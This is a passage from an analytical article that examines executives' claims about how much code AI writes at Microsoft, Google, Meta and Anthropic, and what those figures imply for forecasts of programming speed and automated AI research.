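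Nadella did not mention Windows in his answer. Windows is an old product with a lot of C++, so it is unlikely to be among the projects with a 20–30% share. A much smaller amount of AI code could still cause serious bugs, since one wrong line is enough. The .NET maintainers reverted their agent's code about as often as everyone else's, but that was a different product with its own reviewers. To test the claim about Windows, Microsoft or an outside investigator would have to trace specific faults to the changes that caused them and determine whether AI wrote those changes.

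## How the figure was used in forecasts, and what happened next

Journalists often printed Nadella's estimate next to much larger numbers, most from people who had spoken before him. The day after LlamaCon, Cyber Daily's *Microsoft says 20–30% of its code is written by AI* (2025) set it beside 30% for Google and Kevin Scott's forecast of 95% by 2030. The Express Tribune also compared it with Google's number and predicted, without attribution, that the share would rise steadily. Neither outlet calculated anything from these figures, but a reader who sees 25% for 2025 and 95% for 2030 together will tend to assume a steady rise between them, and may also assume that programmers will speed up at the same rate.

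### The numbers quoted with it

Google's number came from its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who worded it differently each time. In October 2024 he told investors that AI was generating "more than a quarter of all new code" at Google, which engineers then reviewed and accepted, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse #113*. On Alphabet's *2025 Q1 Earnings Call* on 24 April 2025, five days before LlamaCon, he recalled this as 25% of checked-in code that "involves people accepting AI-suggested solutions", and said that it was now "well over 30%". "Involves" is ambiguous, because if a programmer checks in 100 lines and 10 of them came from AI, the figure could include either 10 lines or all 100.

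Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026) reported that Pichai's figure then rose to 50% in autumn 2025 and 75% in April 2026. By then his wording had changed back to code that AI generates and engineers approve, according to Kanchwala's *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated* (2026). Chandra and Tabachnyk had already calculated a 50% share for June 2024 by counting characters. Combining their figure with Pichai's from October 2024 would suggest that AI's share at Google had halved in four months.

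According to GeekWire, Zuckerberg bet that AI would do "maybe half the development" of Llama within a year, and more after that. That year ended in April 2026, when Semafor reported that Meta was aiming for levels similar to Google's by midyear. Meta reportedly wanted 65% of engineers to use AI for more than 75% of the code they commit. Meeting that target would put AI's share of the code at 49% or more if all engineers commit equal amounts. But the target can't settle whether Zuckerberg was right, because it isn't a result and it covers only code. Developing a language model also involves designing it, running experiments and testing the results.

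Scott made his forecast in the 20VC podcast episode *Microsoft CTO on Where Value Accrues in an AI World*, released on 31 March 2025. According to TechSpot, he predicted that AI would generate 95% of code by 2030, now four years away, but added that "authorship is still going to be human". He seems to have pictured programmers describing what they want and leaving the typing to AI. If so, the other 5% doesn't measure how much human work would remain.

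Dario Amodei made the boldest forecast, in an interview that The Singju Post (2025) dates to 11 March. According to the Council on Foreign Relations transcript, he expected AI to be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months and said it might be writing "essentially all of the code" in twelve months.

The first part of Amodei's forecast was wrong for the industry as a whole. His six months ended in September 2025, and Google, which had better access to AI than most companies, was only at about 50% that autumn. Whether he was right about Anthropic depends on what is counted. Redwood Research estimated that AI wrote close to 90% of the company's code in that period if throwaway scripts are included, but about 50% of merged lines. In October 2026, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* reported that Anthropic had said in a securities filing that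 Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions. By that measure, Anthropic passed 90% at most about a year late. Amodei had hedged more about AI writing "essentially all" code, which had not happened at Google or Anthropic by March 2026.

### Drawing a curve from 25% to 95%

Because a share can't pass 100%, forecasters often extend it with a logistic curve rather than a straight line. This S-shaped curve rises slowly at first, fastest in the middle, and slowly again near the top. On it, the odds, meaning AI's share divided by the human share, grow by the same factor every year. The odds are 1 to 3 at 25%, the middle of Nadella's range, and 19 to 1 at 95%, which is 57 times as high. To go from 25% to 95% in five years, the odds would have to grow by a factor of about 2.25 each year.

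The table shows the resulting curve for several starting points. The 5% in the last row is the hypothetical company-wide share from earlier, calculated by assuming that Nadella's estimate covered only projects holding a fifth of the code.

| Share in 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 37% | 59% | 77% | 89% | 95% |
| 25% | 43% | 63% | 79% | 89% | 95% |
| 30% | 48% | 66% | 81% | 90% | 95% |
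| 5% | 15% | 36% | 64% | 85% | 95% |

Nadella was vague about which projects he meant, and this greatly affects forecasts based on his estimate at least until 2028, while the choice between 20% and 30% matters little after a couple of years.

The bigger problem is that the two figures measure different things. Scott was talking about code in general, presumably new code, whereas Nadella was talking about code already in Microsoft's repositories. Suppose AI had written 25 of every 100 lines there, and from then on it wrote every new line and nobody deleted old ones. For the 75 human lines to shrink to 5% of the total, the 100 lines would have to become 1,500, so Microsoft would have to multiply its code fifteenfold by 2030. Deleting old code would reduce the growth needed, but a company with products as old as Windows would have to delete most of it.

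If both ends of the curve describe new code, it is more reasonable, but it would have been too slow for Google. The curve takes about 2.7 years to rise from 25% to 75%. Pichai's figures rose that much in 18 months, although some of the increase could come from changes in his wording.

### What Microsoft said later

Three weeks after LlamaCon, Nadella said that AI now wrote as much as a third of Microsoft's software, according to *Microsoft helped kick off the AI boom* (Albergotti, 2025). This can't be real growth if he meant all existing code. To get from 30% to a third in three weeks, Microsoft would have had to add 5% to all the code it had ever stored, with AI writing all of the new code. More likely, Nadella or Albergotti was rounding loosely.

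In July 2025 Judson Althoff, Microsoft's chief commercial officer, said in a presentation that AI generated 35% of the code for new products and that this was speeding up launches. Reuters' *Microsoft racks up over $500 million in AI savings while slashing jobs* (2025) reports this, citing Bloomberg News. Microsoft declined to comment.

Althoff's July figure of 35% covers only new products, where one would expect AI's share to be highest, so it is weak evidence of a rise from Nadella's 20–30% in April. If AI wrote no more than 35% of recent code elsewhere in the company, at least 57% of all the code in Microsoft's repositories would have to be recent for AI to have written 20% of it, and at least 86% for AI to have written 30%. That is very hard to believe, so Althoff's figure is further evidence that Nadella meant only some projects. It is also hard to reconcile with Nadella's "very, very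 high" for greenfield work, if he meant the share of code.

After Amanda Silver declined in late 2025 to say what share of code AI wrote, Microsoft published other kinds of numbers. In a June 2026 post for software managers, Microsoft (2026) said that over 90% of its developers used GitHub Copilot. This is a stronger claim than the 91% it had given Tom Warren, which was a share of teams. Microsoft also said that AI review covered 90% of its pull requests and made them more than 10% faster to complete. These figures don't measure how much code AI writes, because a developer who accepts one suggestion a week may count as a user, and AI can review a pull request that a person wrote entirely by hand.

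On an earnings call the following month, Nadella said that one in three pull requests on GitHub now involved an agent (transcript in Microsoft, 2026). People may well confuse this figure with his April 2025 estimate, since the two are about the same size. But the newer figure covers all of GitHub, where most users don't work for Microsoft, and an agent can be involved in a pull request without having written it.

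Microsoft doesn't appear to have released a newer company-wide figure. In May 2026, Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* dated the estimate to "earlier this year", though it was 13 months old. A month later, Windows Central's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says AI tokenmaxxing is costly* still gave "up to 30%" as the company's figure. AI's share of Microsoft's new code has almost certainly risen since April 2025, because its developers use agents much more, but nobody outside the company can say by how much.

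By November 2026 Nadella was more interested in the difficulty of checking code. In his interview with Gergely Orosz for The Pragmatic Engineer podcast, which Constantin also covered, he argued that code used to be the engineer's input and was now the model's output, and that the easier it became to generate, the harder it became to verify. In Huxiu's edited Chinese transcript, *微软CEO 纳德拉深度访谈* (2026), he applies this to Windows. The Windows team was building a process to turn crash records into automatic fixes, but its build system had not changed, and the hard part was fitting the fixes into it.

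### From share of code to speed

Suppose that writing code takes a fraction c of a team's working time, and that AI writes a fraction s of the code at no cost in human time. The team now needs only 1 − c × s of the time it used to need, so

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c × s)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much faster a program gets when they speed up only one part.

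In reality someone usually has to check what AI has written. If checking takes a fraction r of the time that writing the same code by hand would have taken, then

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − c × s × (1 − r))

Here are both versions for a team that spends 30% of its time writing code.

| AI's share of the code | Speed-up with no checking | Speed-up if checking takes half as long as writing |
|---|---|---|
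| 25% | 1.08 | 1.04 |
| 50% | 1.18 | 1.08 |
| 75% | 1.29 | 1.13 |
| 90% | 1.37 | 1.16 |
| 100% | 1.43 | 1.18 |

If AI's share goes from Nadella's 25% to Amodei's 90%, the team works at 1.37 times its old speed instead of 1.08 times. Even at 100%, it works at less than 1.5 times its old speed, because the other 70% of the job takes as long as before. If checking and repairing AI's code takes longer than writing it by hand, r is above 1 and the team slows down as AI's share rises. That is one possible explanation for the slowdown in METR's first trial.

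This model suits code completion fairly well but suits agents badly, because an agent may also write the tests, find the bugs and draft the design, which the formula doesn't count as writing code. For agents, one has to add up AI's share of each kind of work. If AI does 90% of the coding (30% of the job), half of the testing and debugging (another 30%), and a fifth of everything else, it does 27% + 15% + 8%, or half of the whole job. The team is then twice as fast, before accounting for time spent checking, even though AI's share of the code is still 90%, as in the table.

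Amodei made an informal version of this argument in his 2025 interview. He expected AI to make programmers more productive as long as it did small parts of the job badly, such as judging whether a design is secure. But he thought AI would eventually take over those "little islands" too. If AI does 90% of the entire job, the people doing the rest are ten times as fast, and at 95% they are twenty times as fast. When AI's share of the code alone goes from 90% to 95%, the speed-up rises only from 1.37 to 1.40.

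The formula has other weaknesses for agents. It holds the amount of work fixed, although a team that can produce code with little effort will build things it would otherwise have skipped. It also leaves out that one person can supervise several agents at once, or spend hours waiting for one.

### Two companies with high shares

According to Infobae, Anthropic also reported in its filing that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company's earlier figure, for code merged in the second quarter, was 8 times. Such a large jump in one quarter suggests the two figures measure different things. Both are far above METR's estimate of a roughly twofold speed-up.

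Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported no significant speed-up, according to Decrypt's October 2026 article *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI was writing most of the laboratory's production code, but DeepMind's internal index of model capability had kept rising at a steady rate. One DeepMind model scored above the trend, which the laboratory attributed to more computing power and investment. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes.

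The last number explains much about the others. The table gives a speed-up of 1.13 for the software work when AI writes three quarters of the code and people check it in half the time it would take to write. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in an index that also rises with computing power. But Google DeepMind's own account has been inconsistent. In an interview that The News International reported on in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of its leaders, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains.

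Forecasters who want to know when AI will automate research now have better evidence than the share of code AI writes, which has little room left to rise at a company where it already exceeds 90%. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate's reliance on ratings by Anthropic's own models is a serious weakness, but it covers research and development as a whole rather than only coding.

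The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the "AI 2027" scenario, relies mainly on an estimate of how much AI is already speeding up one laboratory's research. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 2026 reports that all its authors thought AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless there was a substantial deliberate slowdown. A research speed-up is closer to what the group is trying to predict than the share of code written by AI, but it is harder to measure. A forecaster who started from a speed-up of 1.1 times, the bottom of METR's range for Anthropic, would have much less reason to expect such an early date.
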